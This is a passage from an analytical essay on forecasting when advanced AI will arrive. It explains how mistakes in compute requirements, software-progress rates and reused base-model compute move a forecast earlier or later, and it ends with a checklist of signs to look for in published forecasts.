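| Yearly growth overstated, 10,000× still to go | 1.4–3.3× | Early | 53–101 | 15–35 | 6–16 |

Mistakes that make a forecast too early are mostly larger than those that make it too late. If growth stays near its recent pace, overstating the rate of software progress or leaving the base model's compute out of the requirement can make the forecast more than a year too early, while leaving reused compute out of the supply makes it a few months too late at most. If growth slows and training runs are frequent, leaving out reuse can make the forecast as much as two years too late, but the other errors grow too.

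The slowdown also makes reuse look more important than it is. If compute doubles each year, closing a 10,000× gap takes 13 years, so a one-year delay is less than a tenth of the wait. The shift as a share of the whole wait is ln M / ln(R/E), which doesn't depend on the growth rate. A 20-fold mistake on a 10,000× gap therefore always shifts the forecast by about a third of the wait. Reuse accounts for a larger share in a slowdown only because the bonus itself is larger.

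The size of the remaining gap determines which error brings a forecast forward more. Suppose one forecast understates the requirement 20-fold because it omits inherited compute, and another assumes software improves 10× a year when the true rate is 3×. If hardware grows 3.6× a year, the two errors move the date equally when the true gap is about 7,500×. The software error matters more for larger gaps. With a gap of 100×, it brings the date forward by about eight months, while omitting inherited compute still brings it forward by 15, enough to make the forecaster think developers have nearly reached the requirement.

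Faster progress would reduce how far level errors shift the forecast date. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define its arrival as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They changed their view based on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. Doubling the pace squares the yearly growth factor, from 10.8-fold to about 117-fold, so every level error shifts the date by half as many months. Leaving out yearly reuse then moves the date by less than a day.

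Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. A forecast that leaves out four-month reuse and double-counts a small efficiency gain may still give the right date, and correcting only one of the mistakes would make it worse. Using a single best guess for each input also hides such errors. According to Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticised Cotra's model for using fixed values instead of distributions for chip prices and algorithmic efficiency. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median. A forecast that draws its inputs at random should draw the growth rate first and calculate the reuse bonus from it, because independent draws would combine fast growth with a bonus that only slow growth can produce.

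### Signs to look for in a published forecast

Most of these mistakes leave traces that a reader can find without access to the forecaster's spreadsheet.

- The requirement comes from the brain or a scaling law, and the supply is a budget multiplied by FLOP per dollar. Unless the forecaster adds a term for reuse, the date is somewhat late.
- The requirement is a multiple of a named model. Check whether that model had a base, and whether the compute figure includes it. A surprisingly cheap reasoning model is the likeliest place to find a missing base.
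- Recorded compute jumps in the year when a developer starts a new pretraining run, while capability stays on trend. The earlier figures probably left out an inherited base.
- The software rate comes from the cheapest model to reach an existing score. That is a catch-up rate, and the date is probably early if the forecast applies it to the largest runs.
- A software rate estimated from finished models appears next to a separate multiplier for reasoning, data or distillation. The reader should ask which gains the first estimate already contains.
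- The forecast implies that developers should already have succeeded. With 3.6-fold hardware growth and 60× software progress, effective compute would grow about 47,000-fold in two years. On Davidson's estimate of the gap, AI that could do a fifth of cognitive tasks two years ago would be able to do all of them today.

When a forecast depends on a reference model, a reader can also repeat the calculation with another model of about the same ability and release date. The two dates should be nearly the same. If they differ by Δ years, one model's compute is miscounted relative to the other's by a factor of g^Δ. At 10.8-fold annual growth, a difference of 1.3 years suggests a relative miscount of about 22-fold, probably because one of the figures leaves out a base model's compute.
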